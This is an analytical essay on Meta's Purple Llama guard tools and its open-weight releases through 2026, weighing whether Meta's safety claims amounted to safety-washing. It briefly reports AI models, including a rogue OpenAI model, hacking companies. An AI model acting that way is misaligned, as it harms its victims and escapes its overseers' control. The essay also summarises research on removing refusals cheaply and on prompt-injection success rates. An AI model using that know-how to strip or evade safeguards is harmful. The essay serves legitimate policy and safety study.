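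The resulting document, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), came out on 23 July and included a section on open models. It says start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, businesses and governments can run them on sensitive data, and researchers need them. It adds that open models have strategic value because they could become global standards. The plan calls the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer", but says the government should create a supportive environment.

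The plan asks NTIA to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. A year earlier, the same agency had proposed a system for deciding when to restrict them. The plan calls for the federal government to evaluate national security risks in the most advanced AI systems, but its case for open models does not rely on deployers' filters.

The administration seems to have gone further in August 2026. It told AI developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters report (*Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, The Straits Times, 2026). NTIA had recommended that officials decide which dual-use models to test before anyone published the weights. If the sources are right, the government will do less testing of open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after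 release, than of closed models, which their operators can still fix.

### Meta's own rule for withholding a model

In June 2023, two senators asked Meta whether it had any rule for deciding when a model was too capable to publish. Meta's first detailed public answer was its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, which fulfilled a promise it and other companies had made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

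Meta begins the framework with outcomes it wants to prevent, such as a fully automated attack on a well-defended company network or the spread of known biological or chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. Meta then assesses how much a model would contribute to such an outcome and assigns one of three risk levels.

| Risk level | Test | What Meta says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the threat scenarios, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development and limit access to a small number of experts |
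| High | The model gives significant help towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out | Withhold the model, limit access to the core research team and try to bring the risk down to moderate |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant help towards any scenario | Consider release, with mitigations that suit the risk |

The framework conflicts somewhat with Meta's earlier advice to NTIA that policy should not focus on whether a company releases weights. It rules out releasing a model with a dangerous enough capability, whatever deployers might do afterwards. It therefore addresses worries about malicious users better than Llama Guard does, provided that Meta tests thoroughly and follows its own rule. The framework is voluntary, and Meta makes the assessment itself.

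The word "uniquely" can also make the critical threshold harder to reach as other companies release more open models. If those models already enable an attack, a new one that enables it equally well may not do so uniquely. NTIA used similar reasoning when it counted only the risk that a release adds to weights already in circulation. This is a sensible way to judge whether withholding one model would achieve anything.

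If Meta plans to publish the weights, an optional filter should do little to lower a high risk rating to moderate, because the threat scenarios involve people who would not install it.

### The April 2025 tools

In April 2025, two months after the framework, Meta released Llama Guard 4, LlamaFirewall and other tools. The announcement was mainly for developers and security teams. Meta wanted to better protect people who build on Llama, and it also started a programme to give selected organisations early or free access to defensive tools.

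The first edition of CyberSecEval mostly looked for ways in which a model could do harm. With version 4, Meta also wanted to show that a capable model could be useful for defence. It added a test, developed with the security company CrowdStrike, of how well models help the staff who monitor a company's systems for intrusions, and another of whether models could repair security flaws in software automatically.

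This policy message is easier to reconcile with open weights. A hospital's security team can benefit from a good open model even if criminals have the same model without safeguards. It is harder to say whether the hospital is safer overall, since attackers can also use the model to find flaws. Zuckerberg later made the defender's advantage a central part of his case, without mentioning the benchmark.

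### From Llama to a closed Muse Spark

Zuckerberg was more guarded about open release by July 2025. In a short statement on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. He had expressed similar caution in 2023, when he told senators that Meta did not release everything and would reconsider if models came close to superintelligence. But in the 2024 letter he had presented open release as the safer path, and he now treated it as a decision to make model by model.

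In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, and kept the weights private. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* explains the launch decision and covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control over the model. Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for "deployment within Meta AI", its own assistant. The finding covers only a service in which Meta runs the model and can add filters, watch for misuse and make corrections. It does not establish that publishing the weights would have been equally safe.

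Safety was probably not the main reason for the change. According to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, a longer version of the Reuters report, Meta turned away from open models after the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025. It then spent heavily on a new superintelligence team. In August 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would resume open releases now that this team was "up and running", which suggests that the pause was due more to reorganisation than to a danger Meta had found.

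The closed launch made Purple Llama less relevant to Meta's newest model, because Meta could build safeguards into its own service and did not need to persuade other companies to install them.

### Muse Glimmer and the missing filter

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion parameters that runs on a single graphics card. It is meant for agents, programs that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Meta made it by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger model, Muse Spark.

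*Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's page for the version that runs on home computers, lists the released components: the full weights, two compressed versions, a component for reading images and a small helper model that speeds up text generation. The release includes no filter or other guard model. Meta "strongly" recommends running Glimmer inside a larger system with additional guardrails, such as asking a person to confirm any action that cannot be undone. The page does not mention Purple Llama or any of its tools.

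One sentence on the page looks like a remnant of the older approach. Meta writes that it tested systems made up of "Muse Glimmer models and those safeguards", with the safeguards filtering prompts and responses, but it doesn't identify the safeguards earlier on the page. The Llama 3.1 model card has almost the same sentence, with "Llama Guard 3" in place of "those safeguards". That card also told developers to deploy Llama Guard 3, Prompt Guard and Code Shield with their models. Meta evidently still tests its models with filters, but it doesn't tell people who download Glimmer which ones.

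Deployers can still use the older tools. Llama Guard labels text from any model, so a bank could run it alongside Glimmer. The omission matters little to a company that already knows Purple Llama, but a newcomer has to search for a suitable filter or do without one. Meta told NTIA in 2024 that it equipped deployers to act responsibly, and Glimmer's page does this less well than the Llama 3.1 card did.

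AI agents still need such protection. In a test of attacks on agents, Meta reported that attackers succeeded 28.4% of the time against Glimmer, 25.6% against Gemma4-31B, a Google model of similar size, and 40.3% against Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The scores suggest that Glimmer's training gives it reasonable resistance for its class, but at that rate an agent with access to someone's email could still do a lot of damage. Meta had built Prompt Guard and LlamaFirewall to reduce this risk.

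Meta relied mainly on safeguards in the model itself. It trained Glimmer on examples of safe behaviour, penalised violations during further training and taught it to limit the personal information it passes on. Everyone who downloads the model gets these protections, but they can also try to train them away. Hugging Face says a light form of retraining requires, in practice, at least one professional graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. That figure is for ordinary customisation, but someone could use the same method to weaken Glimmer's refusals.

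Meta's best evidence on malicious users is its assessment of Glimmer's capabilities. The model does not count as "Frontier AI" under Meta's current rules, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway and rated it moderate risk or lower in all three areas. Meta ran separate tests for chemical and biological risks, but inferred the ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control from the stronger Muse Spark, which had received the same rating in both.

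Glimmer scored about as well in those tests as the two rival models of its size. It did best of the three on a set of biology questions and a set about laboratory procedures, and worst on a set about laboratory troubleshooting. It scored below Kimi K3, a larger open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on all six tests. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats.

This is a much better version of the marginal-risk argument than the one Meta gave NTIA, because Meta compares the new model with weights that people can already download and publishes the scores. The page does not describe tests on a copy of the model that had been trained not to refuse, which would be closer to what an attacker would use. Still, this kind of evidence helps in assessing the risk from malicious users, unlike Llama Guard's accuracy.

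Meta also departed from Llama's licensing by releasing Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that gives users broad rights and does not include Meta's old list of forbidden uses. The page mentions a separate usage policy, but Apache 2.0 does not make compliance with it a condition of using the model. The licence gives Meta a better claim to the term "open source" and, for models outside the systemic-risk category, to Europe's exemption. But Meta gives up most of a legal tool that it had described to NTIA as part of responsible release.

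### The August 2026 essay

Meta published Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone* on the day of Glimmer's release. In it, he proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety", expanding on an idea that took up only a few lines of his 2024 letter. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, counted 23 uses of "balance of power", 16 of "open source" and none of "Llama". The essay also does not refer to Purple Llama or any of its tools by another name.

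Zuckerberg compared a world in which one person has a powerful AI with one in which everyone does. A single person with a superintelligent hacking system could break into almost anything, he wrote, but if everybody had one, people would use them to find and fix the weaknesses in every system. Similarly, he argued that a superintelligent lawyer would give one litigant an unfair advantage, but courts would be fairer if both sides had one. He thought the most dangerous outcome would be for a few companies to keep powerful models to themselves.

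This argument does not depend on deployers installing filters, because its premise is that some people will misuse AI and others will be able to stop them. It therefore addresses malicious users more directly than anything Meta had claimed for Llama Guard. But it holds only if defence keeps pace with attack. That is plausible for a large company that can repair its software in a day, but less so for a small hospital with old equipment, and a biological weapon might spread faster than anyone could develop a vaccine.

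Zuckerberg's example from that summer gives his view of cybersecurity some support. The Straits Times reported that after a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model in its defence because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. The case shows that open weights can be valuable in an emergency, but one incident cannot settle whether they help defenders more than attackers overall.

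He also claimed that open-source systems have proven more secure partly because people can "easily upgrade to the latest most secure versions". This is true of most software, but the claim is hard to reconcile with what Meta had earlier conceded about patching open models.

Zuckerberg called for humility about biological and chemical weapons because there were few precedents. He thought it would be easier to control physical materials than knowledge, which agrees with much of what NTIA had written about intervening downstream. He wrote that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples began to appear. The adjustment would apply only to later releases of an open model, so waiting for harmful examples is riskier than with a closed one.

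The safety measures he proposed were mostly for companies and governments. Developers would give the government early versions of their models during training and provide engineers to help secure critical systems. They would also work with law enforcement to identify people misusing their services, which is much harder when someone runs a downloaded copy. At Meta, the independent board of directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. This is a useful check, though Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta remains founder-controlled.

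His requests to policymakers concerned competition. He wanted fewer restrictions on training data for American developers, and protection for distillation, the method Meta had used to make Glimmer. He opposed limits on the use of foreign open models but supported continued export controls on chips. He warned that delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk.

Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, disputed the premise that people could control such systems. He told Fortune (2026) that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. His concern goes beyond misuse by deployers, so Llama Guard would not have addressed it even if every deployer had used it.

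### Why the tools dropped out of the case

Neither the essay nor Glimmer's page gives a reason for leaving out Purple Llama. Branding may be part of the reason, since the name Llama Guard fits awkwardly with a model called Muse. But Meta could have renamed the tool or referred to filters in general, as it did on Glimmer's page.

The change in government probably mattered more. The Biden administration had asked companies for safety commitments and evidence, and a free filter gave Meta something concrete to show. The Trump administration already supported open models for economic and strategic reasons, so Meta had less need to reassure it. The kind of model also changed. Glimmer can act on a user's computer, and a classifier for hateful or criminal text covers only a small part of what could go wrong.

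In these documents, Meta stopped presenting its free tools as a reason to trust open release. This does not mean that Meta gave up on safety work. Glimmer's page contains more about dangerous capabilities than the four passages on tools in the 2024 submission.

### The White House accord and Muse Spark Open

On 29 September 2026 Meta signed a White House accord on superintelligence with President Trump, alongside Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord has no legal force. The Associated Press described it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are ways for developers to govern themselves, and are close to the board oversight that Zuckerberg had announced in August. Meta had linked Purple Llama to the White House commitments of 2023 because those included testing models for cyber risks. Nothing in the accord, as the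 Associated Press described it, relates as clearly to a filter that other companies install.

Two weeks later, on 15 October, Meta released a much larger open model, described in its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta built the model for coding and agents. It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, and can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that in the same week Meta announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it said rivalled the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Meta had therefore not gone back to publishing all its frontier models.

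The order of release resembles the staged approach that Anthony Barrett recommended to NTIA in 2024. Muse Spark was available through Meta's own services for about six months before an open version appeared. Meta may have had commercial reasons for the delay, but it gave the company time to see how people used the model while it could still make changes.

Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reported that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify open weights and run them independently. Meta said that the model has "strong safeguards" and had met release criteria based on the company's scaling framework. The article mentions no accompanying filter. Modification is the main threat to safeguards of this kind, so their value depends on how well they survive it. Extra training is a reasonable response if it makes them harder to remove.

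Customers can also use the model through hosting companies such as Groq and Together AI, which could run a filter for them, or get the weights through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

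## How well the tools work, and whether the argument was safety-washing

Meta no longer relies on Purple Llama in its policy case, but deployers can still install the tools. In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard stopped most of the harmful output a deployer would want to stop, but it also made the system refuse more harmless requests. An independent test gave much lower scores. Neither result applies when someone runs the weights without a filter, and researchers have removed the refusals from Llama models for under three dollars. The tools' overall effect therefore depends heavily on how many harmful requests reach a system that uses the tools, and Meta gave NTIA no figure for that.

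### Meta's own tests of Llama Guard

Inan and colleagues set aside a quarter of their labelled examples to test the first Llama Guard. At a standard threshold, it flagged 86.4% of the unsafe prompts, and 88.0% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. OpenAI's moderation service was about as precise on the same prompts but flagged only 25.0% of the unsafe ones. They also tried GPT-4 as a filter, and it flagged 94.7% but raised more false alarms.

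The comparison favours Llama Guard because Meta's red team labelled the test prompts by the same rules as the training examples. For instance, OpenAI's service had no category for illegal drugs, so it missed almost all the prompts about them.

Inan and colleagues also tested Llama Guard on two public datasets, using a score that summarises precision across all possible thresholds, with 1 as a perfect result. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on Meta's own prompts, 0.847 on a dataset from OpenAI and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Scores on different datasets are not strictly comparable, because the measure also depends on the proportion of unsafe examples in each dataset. OpenAI's service scored slightly higher than Llama Guard on OpenAI's data (0.856) and lower on ToxicChat (0.588). Llama Guard's score on the OpenAI data rose to 0.872 when the researchers added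 a few examples of each category to its instructions, which a deployer can also do without retraining the model.

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) points out that outsiders cannot repeat the test that gave the best results because Meta did not release the in-house data.

False alarms could be a bigger problem in a real product than these figures suggest. About half of Meta's test prompts were unsafe, and the published results imply that Llama Guard wrongly flagged roughly 11% of the safe ones. If a bank's assistant received 10,000 messages, 100 of them unsafe, the filter would catch 86 of the unsafe messages at the same rates and wrongly flag about 1,100 ordinary ones. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because customers asking about their accounts rarely write anything resembling a forbidden request. But a bank would need to test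 the filter on its own traffic before letting it block messages.

### What Llama Guard 3 changes in a complete system

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on Llama 3, contains a measurement that is more useful to deployers. Meta compared how often a system using its 405-billion-parameter model broke the safety rules with and without Llama Guard 3. Violations fell by 65% on average across Meta's benchmarks when the filter was used. The table gives the results by language when the filter checked both prompts and responses.

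| Language | Change in violations | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | −86% | +102% |
| German | −77% | +37% |
| Hindi | −71% | +62% |
| Portuguese | −65% | +39% |
| Spanish | −60% | +27% |
| French | −59% | +29% |
| Thai | −51% | +39% |
| Italian | −48% | +29% |

All the changes are relative to the model on its own. If Llama 3 wrongly refused 2% of harmless English requests without the filter, it would refuse about 4% with it. If it wrongly refused 10% without the filter, it would refuse about 20% with it, which many customers would notice.

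Most of the extra wrongful refusals in English came from checking prompts. When Llama Guard 3 checked only responses, violations fell by 75% and wrongful refusals rose by 25%. Checking prompts as well brought the fall in violations to 86% and the rise in wrongful refusals to 102%. A service for children might accept that, while a bank might prefer to check only responses.

The benefit also varied by subject. In English, the full filter removed every violation Meta measured on elections and sexual content, but only 62% of those on suicide and self-harm and 60% of those on privacy. Deployers can switch individual categories on or off, so a company can drop a check that causes more problems than it prevents. Meta also released a compressed version that is more than 40% smaller and almost as accurate, which makes the filter cheaper for a start-up that might otherwise do without one.

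Prompt Guard caught 99.5% of prompt injections in test data that resembled its training data, but only 71.4% in a separate set taken from CyberSecEval. Its false alarm rate was about 1% in both tests. The lower detection rate is still useful, but it gives limited protection against an attacker who can send an assistant ten differently worded emails, because only one has to get through.

### An independent test with much lower scores

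*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models from Meta, Google, Nvidia and others on 1,445 English prompts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, the same size Meta had tested, allowed 97.3% of the harmless prompts but blocked only 21.8% of the harmful ones. Meta's 1-billion-parameter version blocked 57.6% of the harmful prompts, but also more than a third of the harmless ones. The best overall performer, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, blocked 82.0% of the harmful prompts and allowed 91.2% of the harmless ones.

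Most of the harmful prompts came from public collections of jailbreaks, and the guard models may have seen some of them in training. So Young also wrote 145 new prompts, nearly all of which the models were supposed to refuse. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. Young advised deployers to test guard models on unpublished prompts.

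The figures should be treated with some caution. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and the sources he lists add up to 1,545 prompts, a hundred more than his total. Some of the new prompts are also hard to call harmful from the text alone. In one, a person claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access the company's vendor database. A receptionist might be suspicious, but the message breaks none of Llama Guard's rules.

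Llama Guard checks for harmful subjects, while Meta built Prompt Guard to detect jailbreaks. Young tested Llama Guard on jailbreaks without Prompt Guard. He also checked only prompts, so Llama Guard could not catch harmful responses. His result is therefore weak evidence about a deployer who runs all of Meta's tools, but better evidence about one who relies on Llama Guard alone and checks only prompts.

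Llama Guard 4, which Meta had released that April, was not among the ten models. Young's 22% and Meta's 86% are too far apart to give a deployer a dependable figure, partly because the two tests measured different things. Both still suggest that a filter stops some harm, so a bank or hospital that can tolerate the false alarms is better off with one.

### What it costs to remove the refusals

About a month before Meta launched Purple Llama, Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had undone the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200. They estimated that Meta had spent about $553,000 on computing for the original model.

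The original model refused 99.03% of 520 harmful instructions from a public benchmark, while the altered version refused 2.11%. With three attempts at each instruction, the altered model's refusals fell to zero. On eight standard tests of general ability, it did about as well as the original, though slightly worse on most of them.

Gade and colleagues had used a crude method to count refusals in that test, searching for phrases such as "I cannot". So they wrote a second set of 783 questions on subjects including weapons, cybercrime and harassment. They hired three people to judge the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The altered model complied with about 99.5% of the questions in most categories and with 90% of the requests for hate speech. A single evaluator rated its answers between moderately and very helpful.

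The experiment supports Tristan Harris's main claim to senators that September, that a small team could remove the safety controls cheaply. Gade and colleagues also wrote that developers who publish weights can no longer rely on filtering either. The experiment shows that the model complied, but not that its answers would have worked, and Gade and colleagues wrote that nobody knew the full extent of the harm Llama 2 could cause.

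Many people would not need to spend the $200, because unrestricted models were already available. Gade and colleagues kept their own altered model private, but they also tested a version of Llama 2 that another developer had trained without guardrails and posted on Hugging Face. It refused 13.26% of the benchmark's instructions on the first attempt.

In July 2024, *Badllama 3* put the cost of removing guardrails even lower, at under $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and under $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version. That same month, Zuckerberg argued that Llama with safety systems like Llama Guard would probably be safer than closed models. Meta had suggested in its March submission to NTIA that removing a model's guardrails took a sophisticated developer with resources, but at these prices money was hardly an obstacle.

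### Attempts to make weights resist tampering

If developers could train refusals that nobody could remove, an open-weight model would keep some protection even against malicious users. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such defences hold up, using 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of these were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

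Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of modification on each model and searched for the most damaging settings. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted a result only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, they could have produced models that agreed to everything but were too damaged to give useful answers.

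Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. The ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90, and most of the hardened versions resisted attack little better. The TAR defence lowered the worst score by 0.12. But the model hardened with TAR scored 0.18 on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary one, so few deployers would want to use it.

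Most of these models are small by 2026 standards, and Hossain and colleagues looked only at defences that make a model refuse. Size alone apparently offers no protection. In a preliminary test of larger models, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 after tampering, against 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same kind of attack. The defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack that used only 2% harmful retraining data, where one cut a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. They might therefore help against accidental or half-hearted tampering.

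Retraining can weaken a model's refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that retraining a model on harmless data, as a company might do to adapt it to its business, made it more willing to answer harmful requests. This is a good argument for Llama Guard. A hospital that retrains Llama on its own documents may weaken the refusals without noticing, but a separate filter keeps working because the hospital has not changed the filter's weights.

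Other researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. NTIA had pointed to unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge after training, as a mitigation that might work for open weights. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning tends to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. Even where unlearning succeeds, a user can supply the missing information in the prompt.

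Filtering the training data looks more promising. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered data appeared to resist more retraining than earlier studies had tried. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That is more than the price in *Badllama 3*, but it would not deter a criminal group.

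Before publishing a model, developers can also retrain it as an attacker would and measure what it can do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and reported that the altered versions did not reach its threshold for high capability, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Open Technical Problems* describes gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to have come with such a test. Such a test does not bind anyone either, but unlike Llama Guard's accuracy, it shows how much harm is possible once the refusals are gone, and release decisions should depend on that.

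The safety report calls the real-world performance of safeguards for open-weight models a key evidence gap. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sets a stricter standard for safeguards during development, which must survive deliberate retraining. It classes guard models such as Llama Guard separately, as "add-on safeguards".

### How many deployers use the filters

The 100 million downloads Meta had counted by December 2023 were of Llama models, not the Llama Guard filter. Even a count of Llama Guard downloads would be a poor measure of adoption. A bank might download the filter once and run it for millions of customers, while another company's servers might download it again every time they restart. Young ran Llama Guard models to test them, which protected no customers.

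A better measure would be the share of requests to Llama models that pass through a working filter. Meta cannot measure this for copies that other people run. Cloud companies that host Llama models could probably estimate it for their own customers, and Meta could ask its partners to publish their estimates. The estimates would still leave out people who run the weights on their own machines, including those with the most reason to avoid a filter.

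There is some evidence that other organisations found the tools worth using. According to *GuardReasoner* (2025), Nvidia built its guard model, Aegis Guard, by training the first Llama Guard further. This counts in Meta's favour, because Nvidia has its own AI researchers and still chose to start from Llama Guard. For the second version of Aegis Guard, Nvidia started from a general Llama model instead.

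Whether MLCommons uses the tools is less clear. The Decoder's *Meta's Purple Llama aims to make open source AI safer* lists the consortium as a partner in the project, along with Microsoft, IBM and others, but a partner may contribute only advice or its name. Meta did adopt MLCommons's hazard categories for Llama Guard 2. Neither MLCommons's involvement nor Nvidia's work shows how many chatbots run a filter.

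### Why coverage matters as much as accuracy

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests to Llama models in a day, and 50 of them (5%) go to systems that run a filter. If the filter catches 80% of those, it stops 40 requests, or 4% of the total. The other 960 reach a model, which may or may not refuse them.

The share of harmful requests that filters stop is the share that reaches a filtered system times the share of those that the filter catches. The table shows the result for three levels of coverage. The 22% column uses roughly the rate that Young found for the larger Llama Guard 3.

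| Harmful requests that reach a filtered system | Stopped if the filter catches 22% | Stopped if it catches 80% | Stopped if it catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 4% | 5% |
| 50% | 11% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 19.8% | 72% | 90% |

If a filter checks only 5% of harmful requests, it can stop at most 5% of them. If it catches 80% of those it checks, Meta could do more good by raising coverage to 15%, which would stop 12% of all harmful requests, than by eliminating the filter's errors. Accuracy would matter much more at 90% coverage.

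Coverage here means the share of harmful requests, which may be quite different from the share of deployers. Even if most companies ran Llama Guard, the people with the worst intentions could go elsewhere or run the model themselves. The calculation also gives every request the same weight, so a filter that stops 40 insults but misses one workable plan for an attack would score well despite the more serious failure. Conversely, giving a helpline number instead of advice in 40 conversations about self-harm would be a considerable benefit, even at 4% of the total.

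### The charge, and the criticisms closest to it

Few critics, if any, seem to have explicitly accused Purple Llama of safety-washing. On the evidence, the charge fits the tools less well than two passages in Meta's policy case: Meta's answer to NTIA about regaining control of released weights, and Zuckerberg's comparison of Llama with closed models.

The critics who came closest to accusing Meta of safety-washing had narrower complaints. Willison criticised Meta's priorities and its accuracy on prompt injection, but did not suggest that the project was a pretence. New America worried about trusting downstream developers, but it was writing a month before Llama Guard existed. Gade and colleagues, writing about Llama 2, concluded that safety training is not an effective defence against misuse once the weights are public. They blamed Meta for overlooking a threat, but did not accuse it of deceiving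 anyone.

"Open-washing" is the related charge that a company calls a product open while withholding what openness normally requires. In Meta's case, the charge concerns its use of the term "open source", and the European Commission's guidelines gave it some official support by excluding licences like Llama's. The charge doesn't affect whether Llama Guard is a good filter, but it matters to the policy argument because a company that counts as open may qualify for lighter rules, and Meta was citing its openness when it asked governments for restraint.

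A fair judgment of whether Meta's argument was safety-washing depends on what Meta claimed, what it wanted the claims to achieve, and whether the tools were useful for anything else.

### Did Meta claim more than the tools do?

Meta's technical documents are mostly candid. Inan and colleagues acknowledged that Llama Guard could make wrong judgements, did not cover its own policy perfectly and might generate unsafe text if someone used it as a chatbot. The Llama 3 report published the 102% increase in wrongful refusals next to the fall in violations, and warned that malicious developers might find new ways to misuse the models. A company interested only in appearances would probably have left out that increase. Joseph Spisak, a Meta product director, told Axios that there was no real ground truth in evaluating models and that Meta was "still trying to find our way".

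In its more ambitious launch publicity, Meta said it wanted to "build trust in the developers" working with open models. Its developer site said that both attack and defence were necessary to "truly mitigate the challenges that generative AI presents", and called Meta's investment in Purple Llama comprehensive. At that point the project consisted of a text classifier and a cybersecurity benchmark. Most product launches include broad statements of purpose like Meta's, and it would be harsh to call them deceptive.

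The policy claims are harder to defend. Meta cited Purple Llama when NTIA asked about regaining control of released weights, which the tools cannot do. In the same answer, Meta conceded that determined actors could overcome any known method, so a careful reader would not have been misled for long. Zuckerberg made no such admission alongside his comparison with closed models. His claim is plausible for unintentional harm, which was his subject, but he gave no measurements to support it.

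### Did Meta use the tools to resist binding rules?

In March 2024, Meta advised the NTIA against legally binding rules and cited Purple Llama's tools as evidence that it already equipped deployers to act responsibly, though the tools were a small part of its case.

After that, the link between the tools and the lobbying is weaker. Meta did not mention the tools when it refused to sign the European Code of Practice, and Zuckerberg did not mention them in his 2026 essay. If Meta had built Purple Llama chiefly to hold off regulation, these would have been good occasions to cite it.

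A company can also oppose a law without safety-washing. Meta had ordinary reasons to object to SB 1047, such as its liability for copies that others had modified. The charge applies only when a company offers a safety measure as a substitute for a rule and the measure does not address the risk the rule targets. Meta came close to this with NTIA, because voluntary filters cannot replace a rule about releasing dangerous weights. Filters could partly replace a rule that requires chatbot companies to moderate their output, though such a rule would also cover companies that would not moderate voluntarily.

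### Meta's defence from marginal risk

Meta's main reply to the underlying objection has been that its models add little risk even when people misuse them. The best evidence it offered in 2024 was the study of chemical and biological attacks in the Llama 3 report. Some teams planned an attack using only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of scientific papers and the ability to run code. Specialists scored four stages of each plan for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success.

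The teams with Llama 3 did not do significantly better, whether they used the 70-billion or the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta had run a preliminary study to check that the sample was large enough to detect a difference. Meta concluded that the release had a low risk of making such attacks more likely. The experiment was a serious attempt to answer the right question, and it weakens any claim that Meta had only a filter to offer. The result would be most relevant to an open release if the teams had used a version without refusals, since an attacker could make one for a few dollars.

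The finding will also become outdated. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open-weight models are about a year behind the best closed ones. Hossain and colleagues note that leading closed developers have warned that their models may be crossing dangerous thresholds. If both are right, open models could reach the same level fairly soon, and a reassuring result from 2024 would not cover them. Meta needs new evidence for each substantially more capable release, which it accepted in practice by testing Muse Glimmer for chemical and biological risks.

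The marginal-risk defence does not address the charge of safety-washing. If Llama 3 gave attackers no meaningful help, Meta was justified in publishing it, but not because of the filter. Meta would have had a clearer case in 2024 if it had argued separately that the filter helped honest deployers and that the capability tests were a reason not to worry too much about attackers.

### Did the tools have value apart from the lobbying?

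Purple Llama's tools have benefits that would exist even if Meta had never written to NTIA. A hospital can reduce harmful responses with a filter it would have struggled to build itself, and can keep that protection after retraining its main model. Nvidia saved work by starting from Llama Guard, and researchers compare their own filters against it.

Meta also kept improving the tools. Llama Guard 3 covers more languages and subjects than the first version, and Prompt Guard addresses part of the problem Willison raised. Meta released more tools in April 2025, when the Trump administration already favored open models and Meta had less need of the tools as an argument. That is hard to explain if the project was only public relations. Muse Glimmer is a less favorable sign, because Meta released it without including or naming a filter.
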